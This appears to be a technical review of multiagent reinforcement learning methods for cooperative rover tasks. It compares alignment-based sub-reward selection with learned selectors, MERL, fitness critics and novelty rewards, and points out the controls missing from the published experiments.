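- Teams in which every rover used the same single sub-policy throughout.
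- Teams that took random actions.

Alignment selection scored highest in both published worlds. In the smaller one, the teams trained on D and by transfer did about as well as teams with a single sub-policy. Klinkhammer and colleagues conclude that no single sub-reward solves the task and that the improvement requires combining sub-rewards.

They show the scores in two charts of "converged performance" and give no values in the text, so the ranking is clear but the size of the advantage is not. They don't plot learning curves because the selector doesn't learn, so any change over time would come from training the sub-policies.

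The text and captions also omit how many times the trials were repeated and how much the scores varied. This matters more than usual because the score has no upper limit. The formula for G divides by the rovers' average distance, and the paper gives no minimum for that distance. Six POIs worth 7 each, with an average distance of 2, would give 21. A single POI worth 10 would add 100 if three rovers happened to get within 0.1 of it, so a few lucky episodes could raise a team's average a good deal.

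*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020), a later study of the rover task, tested coupling requirements from one to four and reports the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

### The smaller loss in the larger world

All the methods scored lower in the larger world, but Klinkhammer and colleagues report that the score for alignment selection fell by a smaller percentage than the others. They take this as a sign that the method handles difficulty better.

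A method that does not use alignment could show the same pattern. If rovers were positioned independently at random, 18 of them in the smaller world would satisfy the requirement at 1.03 POIs on average, and 30 in the larger world at 0.22, a fall of 79 percent. If they moved randomly in tight groups of three, the average would fall only 22 percent, from 2.37 to 1.84. Any method that keeps rovers together should therefore decline less in the larger world than one that depends on chance meetings.

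The comparison also covers only two worlds, which differ in the number of rovers, POIs and steps as well as in size. It suggests that the selecting teams behaved in a more organized way than the weakest baselines, but it doesn't show whether the alignment labels or the sub-policies produced that organization.

### What selection had that the baselines lacked

Alignment selection may have had more training than the team trained on D. Each sub-policy took 80,000 episodes, so the six in the table took 480,000. The table's caption gives 1,000 generations and 40 networks per rover for "all experiments". If that includes the baselines, the team trained on D had 80,000 episodes.

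Counting episodes exaggerates the difference, because most of the sub-policies trained in small teams. Counting each rover's steps gives a fairer comparison:

| Training | Steps simulated | Rover steps simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Six sub-policies | 12 million | 69 million |
| D, smaller world | 2.4 million | 43 million |
| D, larger world | 3.6 million | 108 million |

By this count, selection had about 1.6 times as much training as D in the smaller world and about two-thirds as much in the larger one. Extra training is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The figures leave out the seventh sub-policy and the samples used to build the tree of alignments, a number Klinkhammer and colleagues do not give.

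*Dynamic Skill Selection for Learning Joint Actions* (Sachdeva, Khadka and colleagues, 2021) compares its method with one that trains its skills beforehand, and marks on each learning curve how many steps that earlier training took. It also averages over five runs and shows 95 percent confidence intervals. A similar chart for the 2018 trials could have shown the selector as a horizontal line that starts after the steps needed for its sub-policies and its tree.

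Selection had a clearer advantage in domain knowledge. The sub-rewards are for approaching POIs and for gathering in groups of two, three or four, and the task requires groups of three. Teams trained on G or D had to learn both behaviors from the team's score. Each single sub-policy had only one part of this knowledge.

When Yates and colleagues compared two selectors in 2021, they gave both the same behaviors to "equalize the knowledge". An equivalent step in the 2018 trials would have been to train one network on a fixed sum of the seven sub-rewards. Klinkhammer and colleagues object to fixed sums but did not include one as a baseline.

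The baselines had access to G. Training on D requires computing G for the full team and again without each rover, so one episode with 18 rovers takes 19 evaluations, and 80,000 episodes take about 1.5 million. The difference is that the program that builds the tree can place rovers anywhere, while an untrained team has to reach those positions by its own moves.

Klinkhammer and colleagues leave it unclear whether the selector used G during the trials. They write that an agent calculates the most aligned sub-reward at each step, but their description of the method has agents looking up stored alignments, using a k-d tree in these experiments. The second description is more specific and probably correct. The difference could matter a great deal, because if the program did calculate alignment during the trials, the selector used G and the positions of all the rovers, information that none of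 the baselines had.

### The missing controls

In the trials, teams with several sub-policies and a selector beat teams with a single sub-policy. To show that alignment is the reason, Klinkhammer and colleagues would need to compare them with a team that switches between the same sub-policies without using alignment.

Their random baseline doesn't do this, because it chooses random movements. A rover that takes 30 steps of 1 unit in random directions typically ends up about 5.5 units from where it started, or about 6.7 units after 45 steps. The edges of the two worlds are 12.5 and 25 units from the center, so many of the POIs are out of the rover's reach.

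Random switching between trained sub-policies would be much harder to beat. Suppose a rover has a POI to its east and two teammates to its north. "Go to POI" moves the rover east, and the team policy moves it north. If the rover alternates between the two policies at random, it travels roughly northeast and gets closer to both the POI and its teammates. If the teammates do the same, the three rovers converge as they approach the POI. Over many small steps, random switching therefore works like a fixed compromise between the sub-policies.

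A good control would use each sub-policy as often as the alignment selector does, but at random times. Choosing evenly among the seven sub-policies would not work as well, because a rover would use "go to POI" for only about four of its 30 steps and might never arrive. If the matched control performed nearly as well as the selector, the benefit would come from mixing the sub-policies and not from choosing the right one for each situation. A team that always used the least aligned sub-policy would be another useful check, since it should do worse than random switching if the alignment scores are informative.

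Klinkhammer and colleagues attribute the result to rovers picking "strongly aligned" rewards, defined as those with a positive score higher than every other sub-reward's. They do not report how often such a reward existed during the trials. By the earlier estimate, a rover at a random position in the larger world can affect G only about 2 percent of the time, so most of its choices probably came from labels stored for similar-looking states. Those labels may still have been useful, but the map of the two-cluster world doesn't test them.

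The single sub-policies are a weaker test than they appear, because the rovers start in a cluster and may already satisfy the team rewards before they move. Rovers that have learned only to stay near teammates have no reason to leave the middle, where there are usually no POIs. "Go to POI" is the only one of the seven that gives rovers a reason to travel. The clustered start may even help it, because rovers with copies of the same network and similar initial readings would tend to head for the same POI and arrive together.

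The comparison also omits D++. Klinkhammer and colleagues cite the 2016 paper that introduced it, which shares an author with theirs, as evidence that tightly coupled tasks are hard. D++ outperformed D in that paper, so comparing with D alone leaves out the strongest single reward then available for such tasks.

D's weak result in the smaller world is a little surprising. If the rovers were at random positions, about one POI would have enough rovers at any moment, and the three nearest rovers would each have a positive D. About 3 of the 18 rovers would therefore get feedback, compared with fewer than 1 in 30 in the larger world. Tight coupling is a good explanation for D's failure in the larger world, but in the smaller world the central starting position or the amount of training may have mattered as much.

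The transfer baseline probably understates what a curriculum can do. It did only about as well as some of the single sub-policies, while Rockefeller and colleagues found in 2019 that agents could learn most of their tightly coupled rover tasks only with a curriculum. The two studies' scores are not comparable because they used different formulas for G. But the 2018 baseline trained only on G, and the later study got better results in most cases when it combined the curriculum with D. *Policy Progress Score for Automatic Task Selection in Curriculum Learning* (Rockefeller, Chow and colleagues, 2018), from the same workshop as the alignment trials, proposed a score for choosing the intermediate tasks automatically. Tuladhar and Tumer worked on both that paper and the alignment trials, which used a fixed schedule.

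### Later work and acknowledged limits

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the team trials. Researchers at the same university soon turned to selectors trained on G. Two 2021 studies, one by Yates and colleagues and the other by Sachdeva and colleagues, each compared a new selector of this kind with direct evolution and with Multi-Fitness Learning, an earlier learned selector. Neither study included alignment selection or cited the 2018 paper.

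*Robust Long Term Autonomy Through Local Behaviors*, an Oregon State dissertation under embargo until July 2023, keeps the idea of learning which behavior "matters when". Its abstract lists a learned selector as the first contribution and does not mention alignment scores. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison, so this doesn't mean that alignment selection failed.

Klinkhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a policy for every sub-reward, so more complex tasks will require more training and storage. They consider storage a minor problem because it keeps getting cheaper, and argue that the extra training is manageable because each sub-reward is easier to learn than the full task. They planned to try the method in other domains and to study how to create sub-rewards. They also suggest that a rover could explain its actions by naming the sub-reward it had selected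 and explaining why that sub-reward was the most aligned with G, but did not test this.

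## Experiments in which the selector is trained on the global reward

A learned selector is usually a neural network that takes an agent's observations and outputs the index of a sub-policy from a short list. The agent follows that sub-policy for one or more steps, and then the network chooses again. This method does not calculate an alignment score. The selector can evolve with G as its fitness, as an ordinary controller does, but it outputs a choice of sub-policy instead of a movement.

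### Choosing among finished sub-policies

*Multi-fitness learning for behavior-driven cooperation* (Tumer, Christopher and Yates, 2020) introduced Multi-Fitness Learning (MFL) to let a team work out "which fitness matters when". MFL is meant for tasks where G arrives only after a long series of actions and depends on what several teammates do together. In the paper's test task, rovers had to coordinate to observe POIs in a specific order without being told the order. The paper reports that MFL solved this task efficiently.

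The sub-policies train first, separately and without access to G. Evolution then searches for a selector that earns a high G with them.

To see why this helps, suppose a rover has one sub-policy for reaching each of three types of POI, A, B and C, and follows one sub-policy in each third of the episode. There are 27 possible sequences, one of which is the required order, A, B, C. A network that outputs movements would have to learn both how to reach each type and the right order, from a score that stays at 0 until it can do both. A selector can switch at every step, but a network with fixed weights and no memory tends to give the same output while its inputs barely change. Even an untrained selector will therefore often keep to one sub-policy for a while.

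### Adding sub-policies after deployment

MFL is based on the assumption that the environment does not change after training. In 2021, Yates and colleagues presented Adaptive Multi-Fitness Learning (A-MFL), which lets designers add sub-policies to a team that is already operating.

A-MFL groups similar sub-policies into pools. The evolved network chooses a pool, and a multi-armed bandit chooses a sub-policy from it. The bandit keeps a value for each sub-policy and usually picks the one with the highest value, but sometimes picks at random. The value of the sub-policy that the rover used rises when G is 1 and falls when G is 0.

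The team's score in their test is

G = O_A · O_B · O_C · (t_A < t_B < t_C)

O_A is 1 if the team observed a POI of type A and 0 otherwise, and t_A is the time of that observation. The last factor is 1 if the team made the observations in the right order and 0 otherwise. A team that observes A, then C, then B scores 0, the same as a team that never moves.

When both methods had the same sub-policies, they learned the same general solution. A-MFL learned it earlier, which Yates and colleagues attribute to grouping the sub-policies into pools. With nine sub-policies in three pools, for example, A-MFL's network would choose among three options, while MFL's would choose among nine.

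They then made the type A POIs "sticky", so that a rover got stuck if it came within 3 units of one at a speed below 2. At the fifth epoch of this test, they added sub-policies that could get through the sticky area. A-MFL quickly returned to a score of 1, while MFL could not use the new sub-policies.

That outcome follows largely from the design. In MFL, each sub-policy is a separate option for the evolved network, so adding one presumably requires retraining the network. A-MFL leaves the network unchanged and updates only the values in one pool, which also prevents the new sub-policies from affecting what the rovers do around B and C.

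Yates and colleagues report improvements of up to 90 percent over MFL and 100 percent over direct evolution, but do not explain how they calculated these percentages. A 90 percent improvement could be a relative increase, such as from 0.53 to G's maximum of 1, or an absolute increase of 0.9, such as from 0.1 to 1.

The test also changed only one thing, which suits a bandit. Suppose a pool has two old sub-policies and one new one, and the bandit picks at random in 10 percent of episodes. It then picks the new one at random about once in 30 episodes, and the team succeeds when it does. If A and B both became sticky at once, the team would need both new sub-policies in the same episode, which would happen at random about once in 900 episodes. The wait would probably be shorter because the values of the old sub-policies would also fall with each failure, but a score of 0 would not show which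 pool had caused the failure.

A-MFL relies on people to notice the problem and supply the new sub-policies. Yates and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish their method from fully autonomous adaptation.

In *Influence-Focused Asymmetric Island Model*, Festa, Dixit and Tumer (2024) tested MFL and other methods on a task with eight harvesters, which collect resources, and eight excavators, which clear obstacles. They added a penalty for certain collisions and increased it from one experiment to the next. In averages over 10 trials, MFL learned fastest in every experiment, but its performance fell the most as the penalty grew. Its selector could only choose among sub-policies whose earlier training did not match the new demands.

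Festa and colleagues note that their learning curves leave out MFL's earlier training, so its speed advantage is smaller than it looks. Their own method, which keeps training each type of agent alongside examples of the other type, took longer than MFL but performed better in the end. Alignment selection would probably have the same trouble as MFL, because if every sub-policy causes collisions, changing when a rover uses each one can't remove the collisions.

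### Training the sub-policies and the selector together

Sachdeva and colleagues' method, MADyS, trains both levels at the same time. They test it on a task that combines a coupling requirement, which they call spatial coupling, with temporal coupling, where the team must do the parts of the task in a fixed order. The team receives 1 if enough rovers observe each type of POI together and in the right order, and 0 otherwise.

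Sachdeva, Khadka and colleagues' poster on the method, *Multiagent Learning via Dynamic Skill Selection*, lists six hand-designed sub-rewards. They reward a rover for approaching or moving away from POI A, POI B or another agent.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Each team in an evolving population plays an episode, with a selector for each rover.
2. After every action, the program calculates all the sub-rewards, including those for sub-policies that the rover was not using.
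3. It stores the action and its sub-rewards in a memory that all the teams share.
4. Each sub-policy learns from random samples of this memory, using only its own sub-reward.
5. Evolution keeps the selectors that earn a high G.

A single step can therefore train several sub-policies. When a rover moves toward POI A, the recorded step is an example of success for the "go to POI A" sub-policy and an example of a mistake for the "go away from POI A" sub-policy.

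G influences which situations the sub-policies learn from, because teams with better selectors produce more of the data, but it never becomes part of a sub-policy's reward. This avoids a weakness of the 2018 method, whose "go to POI" policy trained alone and so never learned to deal with readings from other rovers. The drawback is that the selectors evolve while the sub-policies they rely on are still changing. Early on, a selector can make the right choice and still fail because the rover can't yet carry it out.

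The smallest case had two rovers, which had to observe POI A together and then POI B together. One rover learned to choose "go to POI A" and then "go to POI B". The other always chose "go to agent", so it followed its teammate and did not need to know the order. In a larger case, with six rovers and a coupling requirement of three, three rovers chose "go to POI A" and the other three chose "go to POI B".

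A rough estimate, calculated for this report, shows how much the list of sub-policies helps. Suppose both rovers in the smallest case choose a sub-policy at random for each half of the episode, and every sub-policy works perfectly. They meet at A if both choose "go to POI A", or if one does and the other chooses "go to agent", which covers 3 of the 36 combinations. The probability for B is the same, so a random pair succeeds on average once in 144 episodes, and a population of 80 random teams has a 43 percent chance of including a success.

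Learned selection becomes much harder as the task grows. With a third POI type and two more sub-policies, a random pair would succeed about once in 9,700 episodes. With two types but three rovers that must all meet, a random team would succeed about once in 950, if followers always end up with the leader. A selector can't learn from G until some team has scored, so under tight coupling a list of sub-policies shortens the wait for a first score but doesn't eliminate it.

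Sachdeva and colleagues compared MADyS with direct evolution and with their own version of MFL. They gave MFL's sub-policies the same learning algorithm and shared memory as MADyS, so that the remaining difference would be whether the two levels trained together. MADyS did better than both in all their tests and needed fewer simulated steps than MFL. This comparison is better controlled than most in this field, although it leaves out D++. Sachdeva and colleagues also argue that Khadka and colleagues' MERL, which uses proxies without selecting among them, struggles when a team has to be in the right place and in the right order.

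### Sub-policies without hand-written sub-rewards

All of these methods start from sub-rewards that a person wrote. In *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2020) had agents develop their own sub-policies in a simulated three-on-three team sport.

Every 10 steps, each player's selector picks a number z from a set of four or eight. At first the numbers mean nothing. A second network, the decoder, looks at the path τ that the player took over those steps and tries to guess z. The player's movements then train on the reward

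R = α · (team reward) + (1 − α) · p(z | τ)

where p(z | τ) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct number. A player therefore earns more if its behavior under each number is easy to recognize. The weight α starts at 1 and falls in steps of 0.01, to no less than 0.6, each time the team wins more than 70 percent of its evaluation games. With four numbers and α at 0.6, behavior that the decoder can't tell apart adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 to the reward. Behavior that it recognizes with 90 percent confidence adds 0.36.

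The selectors train on the team reward alone, which is mainly +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. After 50,000 episodes with four numbers, one stood for defending and stealing the ball, and two others for waiting near the opponent's goal and shooting. The players also combined these behaviors, with one staying back while the others attacked.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with QMIX and with independent learning, in which each player learns separately from the team reward. Their method learned faster than both, and they describe the final results as within the margin of error. They also replaced one or two teammates with scripted players that the team had never trained with. The table gives the percentages of games won and lost, and the rest were draws:

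| Teammates | Discovered sub-policies | QMIX | Independent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual ones | 46 won, 39 lost | 55 won, 23 lost | 36 won, 46 lost |
| One scripted | 49 won, 45 lost | 48 won, 44 lost | 32 won, 54 lost |
| Two scripted | 52 won, 45 lost | 45 won, 51 lost | 37 won, 58 lost |

With its usual teammates, QMIX did better than the claim of equal performance suggests. With two strangers on the team, it lost its lead.

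A version whose sub-policies trained only to be recognizable did worst, so being recognizable did not make a sub-policy useful. A version with two hand-written sub-rewards, one for scoring and one for stealing the ball, did best, so a designer who can write good sub-rewards should probably still do so. The sport is a mild test, because one player can score alone and the team gets small rewards for holding the ball.

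Yang and colleagues also found that players who kept a sub-policy for 10 or 20 steps did better than those who kept it for 5. Alignment selection allows a change at every step, and Klinkhammer and colleagues didn't test keeping a choice for longer.

Later methods discover skills for groups rather than single agents. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, in *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery*, extract patterns of coordination within subgroups. In the rover task, such a pattern might be three rovers converging on one POI, which no single rover's sub-policy can guarantee. In *Hierarchical Multiagent Skill Discovery*, a central network assigns sub-policies to the agents one at a time, taking earlier assignments into account. This could keep several rovers from switching to the same POI at once. However, the network needs the full state and every agent's observations, and the rovers in the 2018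 trials had only their own sensors.

*Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) applies a learned selector to robot soccer, where four-legged robots choose among trained skills every 0.2 seconds. Unlike the 2018 lookup, this selector has a memory. It trains on goals scored and conceded, plus smaller, more frequent rewards for moving the ball forward, avoiding collisions and staying on the field. No reward is specifically for teamwork. Because the selector is trained partly on proxies, the experiment doesn't show that goals alone would have been enough.

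### Learned and computed selection compared

Computing alignment requires a formula for G and a simulator, while a learned selector needs only one number at the end of each episode. A designer could therefore train a selector on a score with no known formula, such as a judge's rating, if the team can play enough episodes. But the selector can learn only from scores that some team has earned, whereas the program that builds the table of alignments can place rovers anywhere.

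The advantage of learning is much clearer when reward is delayed. In the task where the team must observe A, B and C in order, a single step can change G only when the team has already observed A and B and is about to observe C. When the team has observed nothing, even a step that reaches A leaves G at 0, as every other move does. A table built from one-step comparisons would therefore contain labels for reaching C but none for reaching A or B. Because the lookup always returns a label, the rovers would go to C first, although it must be observed last. A designer could fix this by giving G partial credit for each stage, but would then need to know the order, which MFL and A-MFL learn without being given it.

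Alignment selection makes a rover's choice easier to explain in principle, because it identifies the sub-reward the rover followed, but where G is flat that explanation is little better than a guess. With a learned selector, an observer can see what the agent chose but not why. Sachdeva and colleagues infer the roles of their two rovers from how often each one used each sub-policy, and Yang and colleagues count shots and steals under each number. Such counts show which agent leads and which follows, and they can be more informative about the team than a score for one rover's next move.

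An older method combines features of both. In *Decentralized Coordination via Task Decomposition and Reward Shaping* (Iscen and Tumer, 2013), each rover learned the value of every subtask, meaning the total reward it could expect from pursuing that subtask from its current position, and chose the subtask with the highest value. This choice is easy to calculate and check, and it accounts for delay because the values include future rewards. To keep the rovers from all picking the easiest subtask, Iscen and Tumer trained the values on a difference reward for each subtask. With 12 rovers and 12 POIs, the combination learned faster and reached better results.

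Training the selector on the global reward G worked under favorable conditions. All the subtasks were of the same kind, so their values were on the same scale, and G was their sum. The 2018 sub-rewards don't share a common scale. One rover could also observe a POI alone, so the test provides little evidence about tight coupling.

The published scores don't show which kind of selector is better, because the 2018 trials used a G that varies with distance, while the 2021 studies used ordered tasks in which G is 0 or 1. A direct comparison on the same task would also need a random-switching control, which the 2018 trials lacked. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) uses a similar control in a different field, comparing learned coordinators for simulated missions with baselines that choose at random among sensible tactics. The coordinator trained on two scenarios reached a mean score of 0.454, while its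 random baseline scored 0.339, about three-quarters as much. The coordinator needed about 30,000 episodes of training to overtake the baseline.

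## Experiments that use proxies without selecting among them

Selectors keep the sub-policies separate and choose which one acts at each moment. A proxy can also help a team without being selected. Agents can learn basic skills from the proxy while learning from the global reward G how to use them. A program can also turn G into a denser signal. If such methods work under tight coupling, a team may not need a selector.

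### Two learners side by side

Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (MERL), which Khadka and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines evolution with a gradient learner, a program that adjusts a network's weights using the reward at individual steps. Evolution works on G alone, and the gradient learner works on the agents' own rewards alone. The two run at the same time:

1. Each of ten teams plays several episodes. The program stores every step, together with the reward the agent earned for itself.
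2. Evolution ranks the teams by G, keeps the best and creates new ones by mixing and mutating their weights.
3. The gradient learner trains one further team on the stored steps, including those of the evolving teams.
4. The program periodically copies this team into the population, in place of the weakest one.

The copy then has to compete on G like any other team. If it learned something useful from the proxy, evolution keeps it and builds on it; otherwise it soon disappears. Unlike a weighted sum, this method doesn't require anyone to choose weights for the two rewards.

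Khadka and colleagues explain the idea with the two-rover task in which a fixed mixture of rewards failed. The rovers are R1 and R2, and the points of interest (POIs) are P1 and P2. R1 is closer to P2 than to P1 but has enough fuel to reach either. R2 can reach only P2, so the team should send R1 to P1. But R1's own reward is minus its distance to the closest POI, which draws it to P2.

The experiment compared four learners on this task. A gradient learner trained on G learned nothing useful because it almost never earned any. One trained on a mixture of G and the rovers' own rewards learned to navigate, but R1 settled on P2. Evolution on G alone also ended with R1 at P2, which is much easier to find by chance. Only MERL reached the team optimum.

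An example with invented distances shows why the mixture fails. Suppose P2 is 2 units to R1's right and P1 is 5 units to its left, and R1 moves one unit per step for eight steps. R1's own rewards total −1 if it goes to P2 and −9 if it goes to P1. If R2 reaches P2, sending R1 to P1 raises G from 0.5 to 1, so R1's mixed reward is higher for P1 only if G has a weight above 16. But early in training, R2 can't yet find P2. G is then 0.5 whichever POI R1 reaches, so the mixed reward is higher for P2 whatever the weight on G.

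The same timing probably hurts plain evolution. While R2 is lost, sending R1 to P1 gains nothing, and once R1 reliably goes to P2, R2 gains nothing by learning to get there, so both would have to change together. In MERL, R2 uses its own reward to learn to reach P2, whatever R1 does. R1 then only has to switch to P1 to double G.

### MERL in the rover task

The larger rover tests used coupling requirements of 1, 3 and 7. The main baselines were evolution on G and two gradient methods, MADDPG and its variant MATD3, which use information about all the agents during training. Khadka and colleagues trained each gradient method once on G and once on a mixture. MERL did best at all three requirements and still learned at 7, while the baselines got worse quickly beyond 3.

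The paper reports scores only for a requirement of three. These scores come from an additional test in which evolution had far more training and a choice of population sizes. Each score is the share of points of interest (POIs) the team observed.

| Method | Simulated steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | 2 million | 0.48 |
| Evolution on G, best population size | 100 million | 0.3 |
| Evolution strategies, best population size | 100 million | 0.1 |

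Evolution strategies, the method in the last row, estimates a direction of improvement from many random changes to one network. The step counts include the steps of every team in the population. MERL scored 60 percent higher than ordinary evolution with a fiftieth of the steps, so more evolution on G was a poor substitute for the proxy.

Mixing the rewards did not work either. Khadka and colleagues tried a range of weights with MATD3, and none produced progress. In an example run where three rovers were needed to observe a POI, rovers trained with MADDPG on the mixed reward could find POIs but did not gather at them, so they observed none. A MERL team in the same task split into two groups of three and observed three of the four POIs.

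The baselines don't include D or D++, although the rover task comes from the paper that introduced D++. MERL's advantage over the strongest single rewards for tight coupling is therefore unknown.

Khadka and colleagues also recorded how often evolution kept the copied teams. Random selection would keep 47 percent. In a task where agents chase a faster prey, evolution kept more than that throughout training. In the rover task, the copies helped a great deal at first and less later, as their skills spread through the population. In Keep-Away, where agents try to reach a target that an opponent defends, evolution discarded nearly all the copies, and evolution alone did slightly better than MERL.

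This rate could serve as a running check on a proxy, but it also depends on the learner. In Keep-Away, the gradient methods produced poor copies because they had trouble learning the task. The proxy was unlikely to be the cause, since the team's reward in that task is the sum of the agents' own rewards.

### A value for every step

With MERL, a person must still write the agents' own rewards. Rockefeller and colleagues' fitness critics learn a dense signal from the team's scores. An earlier poster, *Fitness Critics for Multiagent Learning* (Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer, 2019), describes the critics as a way to reduce the noise that changing teammates add to a rover's score.

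Each rover has its own critic, a small network that estimates how well a step tends to turn out from eight sensor readings and two movement values. The critic learns from stored episodes, each labeled with the rover's difference reward, D. To rate a new policy network, the program runs it for an episode, applies the critic to every step, and uses either the highest or the average estimate as the fitness, without using that episode's score directly.

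Suppose a rover visits a POI worth 3 in four out of 20 episodes, and the two teammates it needs are there for only one of those visits. D is 3 in that episode and 0 in the other 19, so evolution on D would treat the other three visits like episodes in which the rover never moved. A critic that has learned the averages gives a value of 3/4 = 0.75 to being at the POI and 3/20 = 0.15 to the first steps, which are the same in every episode. If the fitness is the highest value in an episode, all four visits get 0.75, and staying at the start gets 0.15.

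Like D++, the critic therefore rewards a rover that arrives before its partners. It learns to do this from cases where partners actually arrived, whereas D++ adds imaginary partners. But if no team ever scores, every label is 0 and the critic gives the rovers no signal to learn from.

Rockefeller and colleagues tested the critics with 15 rovers and four POIs on a circle 15 units from the center, where the rovers started. They compared them with D from a single episode and with the average of D over ten episodes with different teammates:

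| Fitness | Requirement 3 | Requirement 4 | Requirement 5 | Requirement 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D from one episode | Learned | Poor scores | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| Average of ten episodes | Learned | Better than one episode | Better than one episode | Did not learn |
| Fitness critics | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |

Critics that used the highest value did better than those that used the average. Rockefeller and colleagues suspect that the highest value makes evolution optimistic, so that it returns more often to rare but valuable situations. But the choice between highest and average may not fully explain the result, because the program also trained the highest-value critics with a different rule, which was faster but less exact and applied an episode's score to every step in it.

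The first column matters for alignment selection because the teams trained on D learned with a requirement of three rovers, the same as in the 2018 team trials, where D did poorly. These teams trained for 5,000 generations instead of 1,000, and G counted a POI at its full value if enough rovers were in range at any moment of the episode. The two scores aren't comparable, but D's weakness in 2018 may have been due as much to the amount of training and the form of G as to tight coupling.

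### Rewarding new situations

A proxy doesn't have to describe the task. *Novelty Seeking Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2023) kept MERL's two learners but gave the gradient learner a reward for variety. A rover's reward is 1 divided by the number of times it has had the same observation in the current episode, so it receives 1 the first time, 1/2 the second and 1/3 the third. Exact sensor readings almost never repeat, so the program first reduces each one to 1 if the sensor detects something and 0 if it doesn't.

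When a rover is inside a POI's observation radius, the program multiplies this reward by the POI's value. A rover that stops at a POI worth 5 and keeps getting the same observation earns 5, 2.5, 1.67, 1.25 and 1 on its first five steps. On the sixth it would earn 0.83, less than the 1 it could earn from an observation it hasn't had before. So the reward encourages the rover to wait a little and then move on, while "Go to POI" doesn't limit how long it stays.

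The main comparison was with MERL in nearly its original form, in which a rover gets more reward the closer it is to the nearest POI. One set of tests had three POIs worth 2 each on an inner circle and three worth 5 each on an outer circle. The number of rovers was always three times the coupling requirement.

With requirements of one and two, the proximity reward did better than the novelty reward. It failed at four, five and six, while the novelty-seeking teams' scores stayed almost constant. With 15 rovers and a requirement of five, the average G was 0.40 for novelty and 0.05 for proximity. G here is the share of the total value of 21, so a team that observed only the three inner POIs would score 6/21, or 0.29. The novelty-seeking teams must therefore have reached the outer circle at least some of the time. Maps of the rovers' positions show the proximity teams mostly stuck near the center.

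MERL's success at a requirement of seven in 2020 therefore doesn't carry over to every version of the task. The 2020 version used much finer sensors, while the 2023 rovers had only eight sensors, used a different map, and trained for 300 generations.

Aydeniz and colleagues separated the effects of novelty and the POIs' values in a test with eight rovers and nine POIs, where some teams trained on only one of the two. Teams that used only the POIs' values learned slowly and ended up about as good as those with the proximity reward. Teams that only counted observations did better, and teams that combined the two did best, so the gain doesn't come from the POI values alone.

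Also multiplying by D helped in the easiest tests but made little difference in the harder ones, where D is usually 0. The other comparison, a more elaborate novelty measure called Never Give Up (NGU), did well when one rover was enough to observe a POI but failed as coupling increased. According to the text, NGU outperformed the basic novelty reward in the easiest case, but according to a figure caption, the novelty-seeking teams outperformed NGU in every case.

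### Learning a local score that agrees with G

A fitness critic learns to predict D accurately, but only the order of its predictions affects selection, because Rockefeller and colleagues choose survivors by comparing two networks at a time and keeping the one with the higher fitness. Suppose the correct fitness values for two networks are 2.0 and 2.2. If the critic outputs 2.2 and 2.0, each prediction is off by only 0.2, but the wrong network survives. The right network survives if the critic outputs 5 and 6, even though those predictions are far less accurate.

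*Learning Aligned Local Evaluations for Better Credit Assignment in Cooperative Coevolution* (2024), by Joshua Cook and Kagan Tumer of Oregon State University, addresses agreement between local evaluations and the team's score. A local evaluation rates one agent, and it is aligned if whatever it rates as better also gets a better team score.

One direct way to enforce such agreement would be to train the evaluation on pairs of outcomes and penalize it whenever it puts a pair in the opposite order from G. This resembles the alignment score of 2018, but that score only measures how well a reward agrees with G, while training would change the reward until it agreed. A designer would no longer need a list of proxies, but would need enough pairs whose outcomes have different values of G, and in a tightly coupled task most early pairs are tied at 0.

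The 2025 thesis *Towards Efficient Multi Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* builds agreement into the agents' policies. When QMIX and similar methods also reward agents for varied behavior, an agent's preferred action can differ from its part in the team's best joint action. The thesis's first method, ME-IGM, keeps the two consistent by transforming each agent's values without changing their order. On SMAC-v2, a set of StarCraft II combat tasks, it did better than earlier methods and matched some that learn by imitating an expert. ME-IGM only guarantees consistency with the joint action that the team's learned values rank highest, so if those values are wrong because the team has hardly ever scored, the agents will agree on a poor action.

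### Several objectives and several specialists

All these experiments compare teams by a single score. Some tasks have several goals that matter in their own right, with no agreed way to trade them off. *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2024) extends D to such tasks. Its method keeps every team that no other team beats on all objectives, and measures the whole set by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area that the teams' scores cover on a graph.

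Suppose one team scores (4, 1) and another (2, 3). Their scores cover rectangles of 4 × 1 and 2 × 3, which overlap in an area of 2, so the total area is 4 + 6 − 2 = 8. The multi-objective difference evaluation (D_MO) replaces one rover's policy with a default, such as staying still, and credits the rover with the resulting drop in total area. If the first team would score (1, 1) after the replacement, the total falls to 6 and the rover's credit is 2. If it would score (3, 1), the total falls to 7 and the credit is 1.

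Evolution then builds new teams from individual rovers' policies and favors policies with high credit, so a good policy can survive even if the rest of its team is weak. Thakar (2026) reports in *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* that D_MO improved performance by up to 20 percent in rover tasks with sparse rewards. In one example, where all the rovers had to observe valuable central targets together, a D_MO team scored 19.5 and 16.5 on the two objectives, while a version without D_MO scored 15.5 on each.

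D_MO inherits D's main weakness under tight coupling, since a rover that arrives before its partners still gets no credit. It also solves a different problem from alignment selection. A designer could treat "go to POI" and "go to rover" as two objectives, but a team that gathers well in an empty corner would then enter the set, even though it is useless for G.

Thakar's second method, Mixed Advantage Pareto Extraction (MAPEX), is closer to choosing among sub-policies. It starts with specialists that have each learned a single objective, much like the sub-policies of 2018, and blends them into one new policy:

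1. Find a gap in the current set of trade-offs, and choose weights for the objectives that would fill it.
2. Draw stored steps from the specialists' training in proportion to those weights.
3. Rate each stored action with every specialist's critic and combine the ratings using the same weights.
4. Train a new policy to imitate the stored actions, giving those with higher combined ratings more influence.

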